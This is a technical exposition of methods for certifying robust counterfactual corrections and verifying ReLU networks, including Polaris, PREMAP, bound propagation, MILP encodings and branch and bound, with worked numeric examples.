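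Stopping rules can also use up the margin. The algorithm of Maragno and colleagues alternates between proposing a correction and searching the region around it for a violating input. It stops when the worst input it finds falls short of the threshold τ by no more than a tolerance ε. The convergence theorem they rely on therefore guarantees only a score of at least τ − ε throughout the region. Even with their ε of 0.0000001, the region may still contain rejected inputs, so it is not yet verified.

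Running the algorithm with a threshold raised by more than ε fixes this. In the example network, with a tolerance of 0.001, a radius of 0.05 and a threshold of 0, the algorithm could stop at (0.57475, 0.77475), where the worst corner scores −0.001. With a threshold of 0.002, every input in the final box scores at least 0.001. When both features can change, the higher threshold adds at most 0.0005 to the change in each.

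Another option is to check the finished region once more against the original threshold and issue a certificate only if the lowest score is above 0. Shrinking the region does not always solve the problem, because the inputs that fall short may lie well inside it.

### Choosing the radius

The mathematics turns any radius into a required margin but cannot say which radius a person needs. When each feature i has its own radius rᵢ, the score can fall by the sum of rᵢ·|aᵢ|, so the condition inside one piece becomes

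g(x′) > r₁·|a₁| + r₂·|a₂| + …

Zhang and colleagues similarly divide the error in each mortgage feature by that feature's radius and require stability for every error of size 1 on the resulting scale.

| Feature | Allowed range | Radius | Radius as a share of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 0 to 0.1 | 0.005 | 5% |
| Credit score | 300 to 850 | 25 | 4.5% |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.01 to 0.64 | 0.025 | 4% |
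| Loan-to-value ratio | 0 to 2 | 0.025 | 1.25% |

Applicants can interpret a tolerance of 25 credit-score points, but not a single number on a rescaled axis. Maragno and colleagues scale every feature to run from 0 to 1 and use the same radius for each, either 0.01 or 0.05. On the mortgage ranges, a radius of 0.05 would allow a change of 27.5 credit-score points, close to what Zhang and colleagues chose. But it would also allow a change of 0.1 in the loan-to-value ratio, four times their figure, so the correction would need a correspondingly larger margin.

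Radii like these do not suit every feature. When property type can vary, Zhang and colleagues require the region to contain at least two types. For their drawing network they require at least three pixels in each dimension.

The radius can account for most of a correction's size. In the smallest mortgage correction that Zhang and colleagues found, the applicant is approved once the loan-to-value ratio falls by 0.0076. To allow for an error of 0.025 in either direction, a suggestion must lower the ratio by about 0.033, more than four times as much. They found another small correction for the same applicant that changed both the debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios, but discarded it because its triangle was too narrow to hold the required box.

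Features with a radius of zero add nothing to the sum, so the margin does not protect against errors in them. If x1 is certain to stay at 0.2, the correction at (0.2, 1.06) tolerates errors in x2 of just under 0.01, twice the limit when both features can have errors. But if x1 slips by 0.01, the network rejects the applicant even with x2 at exactly 1.06. A feature that the applicant does not intend to change may still need a nonzero radius.

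When the distribution of the errors is known, the radius can come from a target probability. Maragno and colleagues work this out for independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation σ in each of k features. For a box of radius ρ, all k errors must lie between −ρ and ρ, which happens with probability

(2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1)^k,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a ball under L2, the sum of the squared errors follows a chi-square distribution. Solving for ρ at a probability of 95% gives:

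| Features that can be off | Radius under L-infinity | Radius under L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96σ | 1.96σ |
| 2 | 2.24σ | 2.45σ |
| 5 | 2.57σ | 3.33σ |
| 21 | 3.03σ | 5.72σ |

Maragno and colleagues point out that this choice is conservative, because an error that leaves the region need not lead to rejection. Suppose σ is 0.02 and the slopes are (2, 2). The 95% box has a radius of 0.045 and requires a score of about 0.18. But if the slopes were the same everywhere, the score would be normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 0.057, and a margin of 0.093 would keep it above 0 with 95% probability. The larger margin also guarantees that every input in the box is accepted, even if the assumption about the errors is wrong.

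The distribution is often unknown, in which case Maragno and colleagues suggest computing the nearest correction for a series of radii and letting the decision-maker weigh distance against stability. In their test on a decision tree, the average distance over 20 cases grew with the radius and jumped at around 0.06, which they attribute to the correction moving to a different leaf. The decision-maker can use such a curve to find a radius just below a jump, where the applicant gets most of the stability without the extra distance.

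### Whether high confidence is enough

A simpler rule would be to recommend only corrections the network is very confident about. Classifiers usually turn the score g into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), where e is here the base of natural logarithms.

Multiplying the output weights and the constant −0.5 of the example network by 1,000 leaves every decision the same, but raises the score at (0.2, 1.06) from 0.02 to 20 and the confidence from 0.505 to more than 0.99999999. The slopes also grow a thousandfold, so the L-infinity radius is still below 0.005. No confidence level guarantees a radius unless we also know how steep the network is.

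For one fixed network with a known constant L, a minimum score gives a guarantee. In the original example network, a score of at least 0.3 gives that guarantee for every L-infinity radius below 0.075 using L = 4, or below 0.05 using the looser bound of 6.

Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, prove a bound on how much a network's gradients near a correction can change when its last layer is retrained. The bound depends on both the confidence at the correction and a Lipschitz constant for the surrounding region, which limits how steep the network can be there. The researchers conclude that corrections with high confidence and flatter surroundings should last longer, though they acknowledge that the theorem does not directly bound how many will fail.

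Their experiments do not separate the effect of steepness from that of confidence. They began with an objective that rewards confidence and penalises steepness. To reduce computation, they replaced it with the average confidence along a straight line from the all-zero input to the correction. On a dataset of home-equity credit applications, retraining with a new random seed invalidated 61% of the corrections that minimised L2 distance, but none after this method had adjusted them. The result does support looking beyond the confidence at a single point.

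Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, argue that high confidence is not enough, because a point can have a high output and still be close to the boundary. They average the network's outputs at inputs sampled around the correction, then subtract the average difference between those outputs and the output at the correction itself. Both they and Black and colleagues tested whether corrections survive retraining, but did not measure errors in carrying out the advice. For such errors on a fixed network, the case against relying on confidence alone rests on the rescaling argument, which needs no experiment.

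Moving further from the original input is not a reliable substitute either. Across six datasets, Black and colleagues found that the distance to a correction explained at most 17% of the variation in how often retraining invalidated it, and about 6% or less in five of them. One reason is that moving away from one decision boundary can bring the correction closer to another, even if the network doesn't change. For example, a network with one feature x and the score 0.2 − |x − 1| accepts inputs between 0.8 and 1.2. If an applicant starts at 0.5, a correction to x = 1 stays valid under any score error below 0.2, the highest limit possible for this network. Moving to x = 1.15 is a larger change, but it lowers the limit to 0.05.

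## Extending the certified region across many linear pieces

A certificate that stops at the edge of one linear piece can leave out much of the region where the network's decision stays the same. Suppose a new applicant to the example network is at (0.65, 0.5), with a score of −0.35. Raising x2 to 0.7 brings the score to 0.2, and the network accepts every input within an L-infinity distance of just under 0.05 from this new point. But h2 switches on at the line x1 = x2, only 0.025 away, so a certificate for this piece alone covers only about half the true radius.

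Zhang and colleagues get past the edge by collecting the accepted parts of neighbouring pieces and fitting one simple shape inside them. Their tool, Polaris, goes through these steps for each set of features that the applicant might change:

1. Follow the slope of the score from the applicant's input to a first correction.
2. Read off the activation pattern there and write down the constraints for the accepted part of that linear piece.
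3. For each unit, test whether the accepted part reaches the border where the unit switches on or off.
4. If it does, cross the border and add the accepted part of the neighbouring piece to the collection.
5. Repeat the tests from each new piece until no more turn up, or until the collection reaches a preset limit of m pieces.
6. Fit a triangle, a simplex (the equivalent of a triangle in more dimensions) or a box inside the collection.

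Polaris then compares the feature sets. It discards any region too thin to have a stable centre, and returns the remaining region whose nearest stable centre requires the smallest change.

### Crossing from one piece to the next

The search for a first correction adapts the fast gradient sign method, originally a way to fool image classifiers. Each step moves only the changeable feature with the steepest slope, in the direction that raises the score. At (0.65, 0.5) the slopes are 1 for x1 and 3 for x2. With a step of 0.1, the search raises x2 to 0.6, where the score is −0.05, and then to 0.7, where the network accepts. A step of 0.01 would have stopped at 0.62, so the size of this first correction depends partly on the step size.

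At (0.65, 0.7), h1 is on and h2 is off, and the accepted inputs in this piece are those with x1 ≤ x2 and x1 + x2 > 1.25. Polaris next checks which borders lead to more accepted inputs. To test the border of one unit, Zhang and colleagues set that unit's sum to 0 and keep the inequalities for all the other units, along with the class and feature constraints. They then solve a linear program to look for a point that satisfies all these constraints.

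| Border | Constraints | Result |
|---|---|---|
| h2 switches | x1 = x2, x1 + x2 ≥ 1, x1 + x2 > 1.25 | feasible, for example at (0.7, 0.7) |
| h1 switches | x1 + x2 = 1, x1 ≤ x2, x1 + x2 > 1.25 | infeasible |

Polaris therefore crosses the line x1 = x2 and adds the part of the both-units-on piece that the network accepts, where x1 > x2 and x1 + 3·x2 > 2.5. It does not cross the line x1 + x2 = 1, because the network rejects every input on that border.

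The search then runs the same two tests from the new piece. Switching h2 leads back to a piece already in the collection. Switching h1 requires x1 + x2 = 1 with x1 ≥ x2, so x2 is at most 0.5 and x1 + 3·x2 is at most 2, which is too low for the network to accept. The search ends after four tests and has found every input the network accepts.

The test works because neighbouring pieces' formulas agree on their shared border, so a border point accepted under one formula is also accepted under the other, and the two accepted parts touch there. If an activation function is discontinuous, the formulas can disagree at the border, and Zhang and colleagues note that their method no longer applies. In a deep network, switching one unit also changes the formulas for later layers, so Polaris has to compute the new piece's constraints from scratch.

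### Fitting one shape inside the collection

Polaris replaces the collected pieces with a single shape, because a list of a hundred polygons is not usable advice. It picks one of the pieces at random, places a random simplex inside it, and moves each corner a very small distance in a random direction. It keeps a move only if the simplex grows and stays inside the collection, and it stops when the simplex can grow no further. For boxes, it moves the sides instead of the corners.

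Checking that the corners stay inside is not enough. Each accepted part is convex, but several of them together may not be. Consider a different network for two features that are never negative:

g = ReLU(x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − 0.5

This is the larger of the two features minus 0.5, so the network accepts anyone with at least one feature above 0.5. The accepted inputs form an L shape, made of two parts that meet along x1 = x2. The triangle with corners (0.6, 0), (0, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.6) scores 0.1 at every corner, but the midpoint of one side, (0.3, 0.3), scores −0.2.

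One sound test is to check whether a convex shape touches the outer boundary of the collection. This boundary consists of the places where the score falls to 0 and the borders with pieces that Polaris did not collect. If the shape has a point inside the collection and never touches the boundary, it lies wholly inside, because any path through the shape to an outside point would have to cross the boundary. Each stretch of the boundary is flat, so a linear program can check whether the shape touches it. In the L-shaped example, the triangle fails because it touches the boundary at (0.1, 0.5), where the score is 0.

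### What the search can miss

The network accepts every point in a shape that passes this test, so the method is sound. But Polaris can fail to find a stable correction that exists, for several reasons.

The slope may give the search no direction to follow. This happens for the earlier applicant at (0.2, 0.4), so the search never reaches a first correction, even though (0.5, 0.8) is a valid one.

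Accepted inputs may also lie in disconnected regions. The one-feature network with the score |x − 1| − 0.2 accepts inputs below 0.8 and inputs above 1.2. For an applicant at 0.9, the score rises as x falls, so Polaris finds only the inputs below 0.8. No chain of accepted borders connects them to the inputs above 1.2, which might be the only ones the applicant can reach.

Even with the right pieces, maximising volume can favour the wrong shape. A right-angled triangle with short sides of 1 and 0.02 has an area of 0.01, but the largest square that fits into its right angle has a side of just under 0.02. A right-angled triangle with two short sides of 0.1 has half the area, yet it fits a square with a side of 0.05. If stability requires a square with a side of 0.05, maximising volume can produce a region that Polaris has to discard.

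The result may not be the nearest stable region either, because the first correction determines where the collection starts, the limit m can stop it early, and the fitting depends on random moves.

### Results on three networks

Zhang and colleagues tested Polaris on networks that evaluate mortgage applications, predict whether a solver can prove a theorem efficiently, and check whether a drawing matches a standard picture of a cat. For the mortgage and theorem networks, they picked 100 rejected inputs at random from the test data. For the drawing network, they removed lines from 100 variants of the cat until the network rejected each one.

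| Task | ReLU units | Features changed at once | Shape | Stable corrections per 100 inputs | Average time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | 1,000 | 2 | triangle | 85 | 20 minutes |
| Theorem proving | 800 | 2 | triangle | 81 | 2 minutes |
| Drawing | 4,096 | up to 20 | box | 75 | 13 minutes |

The corrections were often small. Zhang and colleagues divide each numeric change by the feature's full range and add up the results. On this scale, the mortgage corrections averaged 0.31, equivalent to lowering the debt-to-income ratio by about 0.195 or raising the interest rate by about three percentage points, and the smallest was 0.016. The drawing corrections added one to five lines, two on average.

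The mortgage network took longer than the drawing network, although it has only a quarter as many units. It has five changeable features, and Polaris runs a separate search for each of the ten possible pairs. For the drawings, a generative network trained to complete sketches suggested which features to change, so Polaris needed only one search. The theorem searches were quick partly because they often ran out of accepted pieces before reaching the limit of 100.

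Most of the time went on building linear programs, and solving them took less than 2%. At that share, solving accounts for less than half a minute of the mortgage network's 20 minutes. Polaris also appears not to build a new program for each of the 1,000 units at every piece, because at 60 milliseconds per program that would take about a minute per piece, and the measured time is one to two seconds.

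To see what is lost by imposing the limit m, Zhang and colleagues raised it from 100 to 2,000 for four mortgage applicants, changing only the debt-to-income ratio and the interest rate.

| Applicant | Pieces, m = 100 | Pieces, m = 2,000 | Volume, m = 100 | Volume, m = 2,000 | Seconds, m = 100 | Seconds, m = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 | 88 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 102 | 101 |
| B | 100 | 205 | 10.3 | 26.3 | 191 | 375 |
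| C | 100 | 214 | 9.2 | 21.9 | 141 | 291 |
| D | 100 | 1,325 | 1.29 | 11.2 | 118 | 1,655 |

None of the four searches hit the limit of 2,000 pieces, so each had found every accepted piece it could reach. Three applicants had only 88 to 214 such pieces, far fewer than the half-million that the estimate for random networks suggests for a whole plane. A limit of 500 would have given the same results for these three.

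Applicant D's region grew the most with a higher limit. Raising m from 100 to 1,000 increased its volume from 1.29 to 10.2, but the last 325 pieces added only 1.0 to the volume and took another nine minutes. An implementation could start with a low limit and raise it only if the resulting region is too thin to be stable.

Four applicants and one pair of features are too few to estimate how often a higher limit would fix a failed case. A higher limit can help only when the failure came from an unstable region, and Zhang and colleagues don't separate those failures from the ones where the search never found a first correction.

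### Starting from a box and working inwards

Newer methods start with a box of possible inputs, without needing a first correction, and look for the part of it that the network accepts. The preimage of an output is the set of all inputs that lead to it. Computing the preimage exactly is #P-hard (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025, *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*), so the time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. An under-approximation is a set that lies wholly inside the preimage. It may omit some accepted inputs, but every point in it is a working correction.

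*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Xiyue Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) builds this set from linear lower bounds on the score. If an affine function never exceeds the score in the box, the network accepts every input in the box where that function is positive. Those inputs form a polytope, a region with flat sides.

In the example network, take the square where both features run from 0.5 to 0.9. The sum inside h1 is never negative there, and h2 is at most 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.2, by a method that the next section explains. Substituting these into the score gives

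g(x) ≥ 1.5·x1 + 2.5·x2 − 2.7.

The network therefore accepts every input in the square for which 1.5·x1 + 2.5·x2 is at least 2.7. Equality is enough because the bound matches the true score only at (0.5, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.5), and the bound is not 0 at either point.

This polytope contains 84% of the accepted inputs in the square, measured by area. Splitting the square and computing a new bound for each part can cover more, because bounds are usually tighter over a smaller set of inputs.

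| Split | Polytopes | Share of the accepted area |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 84% |
| at x1 = 0.7 | 2 | 89% |
| at x1 = x2, where h2 switches | 2 | 100% |

Splitting where h2 switches leaves no unit undecided on either side, so both bounds equal the score. The two polytopes are the accepted parts Polaris found, restricted to the square.

### How PREMAP chooses its splits

*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) develops this idea into a general tool. It computes a polytope for the whole box, then estimates by random sampling how much of the preimage the polytope misses. It splits the part with the largest estimated gap, bounds the two new parts separately, and repeats until it reaches a target coverage or a maximum number of rounds. The user can stop it at any time and keep the polytopes found so far.

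PREMAP also uses sampling to choose the bounds. A ReLU whose state varies within the box has many valid linear lower bounds, and PREMAP adjusts their slopes to make the resulting polytope as large as possible. Verifiers usually adjust the same slopes to improve the bound at the worst input. The choice of slope affects the polytope's size but not the guarantee, so sampling errors cannot let a rejected input into the polytope, though they can make the reported coverage inaccurate.

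Early in a run the polytopes are often empty, and every possible split then looks equally useless by volume alone. PREMAP therefore also takes into account how close the sampled points come to satisfying the bounds. Across the control networks that Zhang and colleagues tested, this reduced the number of polytopes by 44% and the running time by 51% on average, compared with choosing splits by volume alone.

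Splitting on a unit in a deeper layer takes more care, because the border where that unit switches can bend. Suppose a feature x runs from −1 to 1 and the sum inside a unit is ReLU(x) − 0.5. The unit is off up to x = 0.5, and its sum lies between the lines 0.5·x − 0.5 and 0.5·x. Requiring the upper line to be at most 0 restricts x to at most 0, where the unit is certainly off. Requiring only the lower line to be at most 0 would admit x = 1, where the unit is on, so any bound that assumes it is off could be wrong.

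According to the PREMAP paper, any plane between the two bounds can be used to keep the polytopes disjoint. A certificate also requires each polytope to stay on the correct side of the real border. Anyone using such a polytope as a certificate should therefore check that the cut keeps it on that side, or have a verifier check the finished region. The problem does not arise when PREMAP splits on an input feature or on a unit in the first layer, because those borders are flat.

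### Coverage, size and speed

The earlier exact method of Matoba and Fleuret took about 53 minutes on a parking network with 20 hidden units and two features, while PREMAP covered 94.5% of the preimage in 1.1 seconds. Zhang and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage on the two smallest tasks in the table and 75% on the rest.

| Task | Hidden units | Inputs | Polytopes | Estimated coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
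| Choosing a parking space | 20 | 2 | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 21 | 4 | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 128 | 4 | 66 | 75.5% | 31 s |
| Landing on the moon | 128 | 8 | 97 | 75.1% | 76 s |
| Flying in formation | 512 | 8 | 677 | 75.0% | 590 s |
| Digit image, each pixel ±0.09 | 600 | 784 | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |

Higher coverage can require much more computation. When Marzari and colleagues ran PREMAP on the formation-flying network with a target of 90% coverage, it produced 1,002 polytopes in 11 minutes and reached 78.7% coverage.

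PREMAP can still be useful when a required property fails somewhere in a box of inputs. A leading verifier found such a failure in one box for the pole-balancing network. In 3.6 seconds, PREMAP produced two polytopes covering an estimated 94.9% of the inputs in that box for which the property did hold. A lender whose box failed verification could similarly offer the applicant part of it.

On another problem, involving a digit image, the verifier timed out, while PREMAP reported 100% coverage in three seconds. Zhang and colleagues note that this figure is accurate only up to sampling error. The two polytopes are guaranteed, but the estimate does not prove that they fill the box.

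*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor, PREMAP2. It splits on the units whose linear bounds are loosest, draws new samples when a part has too few, and passes the consequences of each split to both earlier and later layers. It also reports confidence intervals for the estimated volumes. With 2,000 samples, 90% of these intervals were less than one percentage point wide.

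On traffic-sign classifiers, Björklund and colleagues allowed any colours inside a small patch of the image and looked for the colourings that keep the classification correct. They aimed for 90% coverage within ten minutes. For a network with three layers of 300 units, PREMAP reached this target in 50% of cases and their method in 85%. For a convolutional network with 28,800 units in its first layer, the shares were 36% and 70%.

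On the control networks, PREMAP2's reported gains overstate its practical advantage over PREMAP. When Björklund and colleagues made both tools split on units, PREMAP covered none of the formation-flying preimage in ten minutes, compared with 46.5% for PREMAP2. But in the earlier PREMAP paper, the tool split the same problem on input features and covered 75% in about three minutes. Cutting the range of one feature can settle many units at once, while splitting on a unit directly settles only that unit. For an applicant who can change two or three features, splitting on the features is the better default.

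PREMAP2's closest example to a loan decision is a network that predicts high income from five variables and has hidden layers of ten and five units. Björklund and colleagues wanted to compare its predictions for men and women, and bounding the accepted share for each group took about 35 seconds. The mortgage network that Polaris handled in 2018 has more than 60 times as many hidden units.

### Giving up certainty for coverage

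Marzari and colleagues cover more of the preimage by allowing a small chance of error. Their method, RF-ProVe, trains a collection of decision trees on sampled inputs and turns the trees' accepting leaves into boxes. It keeps a box only if the network accepts all n random points inside it.

If the network accepted less than a fraction R of the box, the chance that all n points would pass is below R^n. To keep that chance below δ, one needs

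n ≥ ln δ / ln R.

For R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, this is 1,379 points. On the formation-flying network, RF-ProVe covered 90% of the preimage with 136 boxes in 66 seconds. About 0.3% of the volume it returned was rejected inputs.

These boxes are not verified in the sense used here, because the test allows up to 0.5% of a box to consist of rejected inputs. In the example network, when a box overlaps the decision boundary, its rejected inputs gather at the corner nearest the boundary. Applicants who change as little as possible are more likely to end up there than a random sample is. RF-ProVe is therefore better suited to proposing boxes for a verifier to check.

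### Choosing between the two routes

The PREMAP experiments compare it with other preimage methods and a verifier, not with Polaris, so the choice depends on what each tool computes. For the applicant at (0.65, 0.5), suppose the correction must tolerate an L-infinity error of 0.05. The total change this requires depends on the region that the certificate uses:

| Certified region | Smallest total change (L1) |
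|---|---|
| both linear pieces together | just over 0.20 |
| one linear piece | 0.25 |
| the single polytope over the square | 0.27 |

The polytope requires the largest change even though it contains 84% of the accepted area. It leaves out the 16% along the decision boundary, where the smallest corrections are, so high coverage is a poor guide to how much an applicant will have to change. Splitting further recovers the missing strip but cuts the accepted inputs into smaller polytopes, and a box that spans more than one of them needs the same union test as in Polaris. After the split at x1 = x2, searching each polytope separately still gives 0.25.

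Polaris works better when one person needs advice about a few features, because its pieces are exact up to the decision boundary and it returns one shape that the person can read. PREMAP works better when the slope gives no direction or the accepted inputs form separate regions, because it searches the whole box. A lender whose model has only a few features could also compute the preimage once and use it for every applicant. This would save little computation for the mortgage network, because the fixed features differ between applicants and the lender would have to repeat the computation for each one.

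## Checking a chosen box of inputs with a neural-network verifier

Polaris and PREMAP build a region from inputs the network accepts. Often, though, the user has already chosen a region and wants to check it. For example, a lender may want to promise approval at any salary between $50,000 and $54,200, and needs to know whether that promise is true. The lender can use a general-purpose verifier, which takes a network and a box of inputs and tries to prove that the network accepts every input in the box.

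The box of radius 0.05 around (0.7, 0.7) is a good test case because solving four linear programs has already shown that its lowest score is 0.1. Large networks have too many activation patterns to solve a linear program for each one, so verifiers compute a lower bound on the score, which takes less computation, and certify the box if that bound is above 0. The methods differ in how far their bound falls below the true minimum.

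### Writing the query

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives the general form of the problem: for every input x, if x satisfies a condition P, then the network's output satisfies a condition Q. Here P says that x is in the box, and Q says that the score is above 0. Verifiers search for an exception, so the user writes down what a violating input would look like:

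0.65 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.75

0.65 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.75

g(x1, x2) ≤ 0

| Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| unsat (unsatisfiable) | no such input exists, so the network accepts the whole box |
| sat (satisfiable), with an input | the network rejects this input, so the claim is false |
| unknown, or a timeout | the verifier has proved nothing either way |

The labels are easy to misread because "unsat" is the result that favors the applicant. Someone who forgets to negate the claim and writes g > 0 will get "sat" for any box that contains at least one accepted input.

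In a real query, features that the applicant cannot change get an interval of zero width. Most networks take rescaled features, so limits in dollars have to be rescaled the same way. If there are more than two classes, a violating input is one where any other class scores at least as high as the desired one, so the last line becomes a list of alternatives.

Version 1.0 of the VNN-LIB query language could not express linear arithmetic constraints, as Ladner and colleagues explain, so it could not directly describe a triangular region of debt ratios and interest rates. One workaround is to add connections that copy the inputs to the output layer, where another linear layer can combine them. A contest benchmark on aircraft taxiing used this for a similar problem. Version 2.0, by Roy and colleagues, makes the workaround unnecessary.

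### Interval bounds

The cheapest method follows the lowest and highest possible value of every quantity through the network. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie between l and u. Split its weight matrix W into W⁺, which keeps the positive weights, and W⁻, which keeps the negative ones. The layer's sums then lie between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

because a positive weight makes its lowest contribution at the lowest input, and a negative weight at the highest. ReLU replaces any limit below 0 with 0. In the example:

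| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| sum inside h1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| h1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| sum inside h2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| h2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| score g = 2·h1 − h2 − 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

A score of 0 means rejection, and a lower bound of 0 does not rule that out, so the result is inconclusive. The bound combines the lowest h1, which occurs at (0.65, 0.65), with the highest h2, which occurs at (0.75, 0.65), although no single input produces both.

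These errors compound with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, saw this when they tried to save memory by replacing some of the intermediate bounds in a more precise method with intervals. The final bounds loosened by 2.5 to 5.6 on four-layer networks with 256 units per layer, and by 750 or more on a six-layer one. The looser bounds were still sound, but one that is off by 750 is unlikely to certify anything.

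### Linear relaxation and bound propagation

Intervals lose track of which input produced which value. Linear relaxation keeps track by bounding each unit with straight lines. Suppose the sum s inside a unit lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it, so that the unit may be on or off. Then

λ·s ≤ ReLU(s) ≤ u·(s − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU curve, (l, 0) and (u, u). A unit that is on or off throughout the box needs no relaxation.

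CROWN combines these lines by working backwards from the score. It replaces each unit's output with the lower line where the output's coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative, which gives a valid lower bound. Repeating this layer by layer leaves an affine function of the original features that never exceeds the score in the box. This function is easy to minimize over the box, because each feature can be set to whichever of its limits gives the lower value.

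In the example, h1 is always on and equals x1 + x2 − 1. The sum inside h2 runs from −0.1 to 0.1, so h2 is at most 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.05. The score subtracts h2, so this upper line is the one to use:

g ≥ 2·(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.5·(x1 − x2) − 0.05 − 0.5

g ≥ 1.5·x1 + 2.5·x2 − 2.55

Both coefficients are positive, so the bound is lowest at (0.65, 0.65), where it is 0.05. This certifies the box. The bound is only half the true minimum because the relaxation allows h2 to be 0.05 at that corner, where its true value is 0.

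For units with a positive coefficient, the choice of the slope λ can determine whether verification succeeds. Take a network with one feature x between −1 and 1 and the score ReLU(x) − 0.5·x + 0.1. Its true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0. Replacing ReLU(x) with λ·x gives the lower bound 0.1 − |λ − 0.5|, which is −0.4 for λ = 0 or λ = 1 but equals the true minimum for λ = 0.5. An extension called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower bound, so the result is still sound if the ascent stops early, though it may be less tight.

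### A mixed-integer program with big-M constraints

An exact answer requires each undecided unit to be either on or off. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) achieves this with one extra variable δ per undecided unit, which must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0

h ≥ s

h ≤ u·δ

h ≤ s − l·(1 − δ)

When δ = 1, the second and fourth constraints force h to equal s, and the first then requires s ≥ 0, so the unit is on. When δ = 0, the first and third force h to be 0, and the second requires s ≤ 0, so the unit is off. The "big M" refers to the constants u and −l, which must be large enough that a constraint has no effect when it should not apply.

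For the box around (0.7, 0.7), only h2 needs such a variable. The program minimises 2·h1 − h2 − 0.5 subject to

0.65 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.75 and 0.65 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.75

h1 = x1 + x2 − 1

h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ x1 − x2

h2 ≤ 0.1·δ

h2 ≤ x1 − x2 + 0.1·(1 − δ)

δ is 0 or 1

The minimum is 0.1, the exact answer. If δ could take any value between 0 and 1, the two upper limits would let h2 rise exactly as far as the upper line from the relaxation, and the minimum would drop to 0.05, at δ = 0.5. MILP solvers typically start with this relaxed problem and then force the fractional variables to 0 or 1.

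Needlessly large constants leave the answer correct but make the relaxed problem useless. With limits of −10 and 10 in place of −0.1 and 0.1, its minimum would be −4.9. Constants that are too small can cause false certificates. In the taller box, with x1 between 0.7 and 0.8 and x2 between 0.55 and 1.05, the corner (0.7, 0.55) scores −0.15. The sum inside h2 reaches 0.25 in this box. If its upper limit is set to 0.05, the constraints exclude every input with x1 − x2 above 0.05, including that corner, and the computed minimum is 0.15. A sound encoding takes its constants from interval bounds or another sound method.

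Liu and colleagues list NSVerify and MIPVerify among the tools that encode units as linear constraints. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) used this encoding to check a formula for the maxima of 18 networks with 72 to 188 units, and every result agreed with the formula to within 10⁻¹⁴.

### Branch and bound

The leading verifiers reach exact answers by applying cheap bounds repeatedly. De Palma and colleagues describe the procedure, which keeps a list of unresolved subproblems and starts with the whole box:

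1. Search for a violating input, and stop if one turns up.
2. Compute a lower bound on the score for one subproblem.
3. If the bound is above 0, discard that subproblem as proved.
4. Otherwise split it in two and put both parts on the list.

When the list is empty, the proof is complete.

A split can cut the range of a feature or fix the state of a unit. Interval bounds fail on the whole example box but succeed once it is cut at x1 = 0.7. In the left half, h2 is at most 0.05, and the lower bound on the score rises to 0.05. In the right half, h1 is at least 0.35, and the bound is 0.1. Splitting on the state of h2 instead gives the exact answer immediately. The score is x1 + 3·x2 − 2.5 when h2 is on and 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2.5 when it is off, and both formulas have a minimum of 0.1 over the box.

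Fixing a unit also restricts the inputs, and ignoring that restriction can waste the split. In the taller box, the branch with h2 off has the score 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2.5, which falls to 0 at (0.7, 0.55). But h2 is on at that point, so it does not belong to this branch. A linear program would handle the constraint x1 ≤ x2 correctly, at the cost of solving one program per branch. The method β-CROWN instead adds a multiple of the constraint to the bound:

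g ≥ 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2.5 + β·(x1 − x2), for any β ≥ 0.

The added term is never positive in this branch, so the bound remains valid. With β = 2, the bound becomes 4·x1 − 2.5, which is at least 0.3, the true minimum for the branch. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that this turns the computation into matrix multiplication, so a graphics processor can bound thousands of subproblems at once.

Fixing all n undecided units produces at most 2^n branches, and the score is affine within each branch. Branch and bound is therefore complete, given unlimited time and bounds that become exact once no unit is undecided. Its speed depends on how early it can discard branches.

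### Hard in the worst case

No one knows a complete method that is fast on every network, and there are strong reasons to think none exists. The usual argument is that 3-SAT can be encoded as a network. In 3-SAT, the task is to find truth values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "A or B or not C". A complete method that was fast on every network would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which would give fast methods for every problem in the class NP.

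Soltanalian's version of the encoding uses four units per clause. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Three units each add 1/3 to the score when their part of the clause is true, and the fourth subtracts the surplus when more than one part is true, so each satisfied clause adds exactly 1/3 in total and a failed clause adds 0. Inputs strictly between 0 and 1 never score higher than the same inputs rounded to 0 or 1. For m clauses, the highest score is therefore m/3 exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether any input reaches m/3 could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

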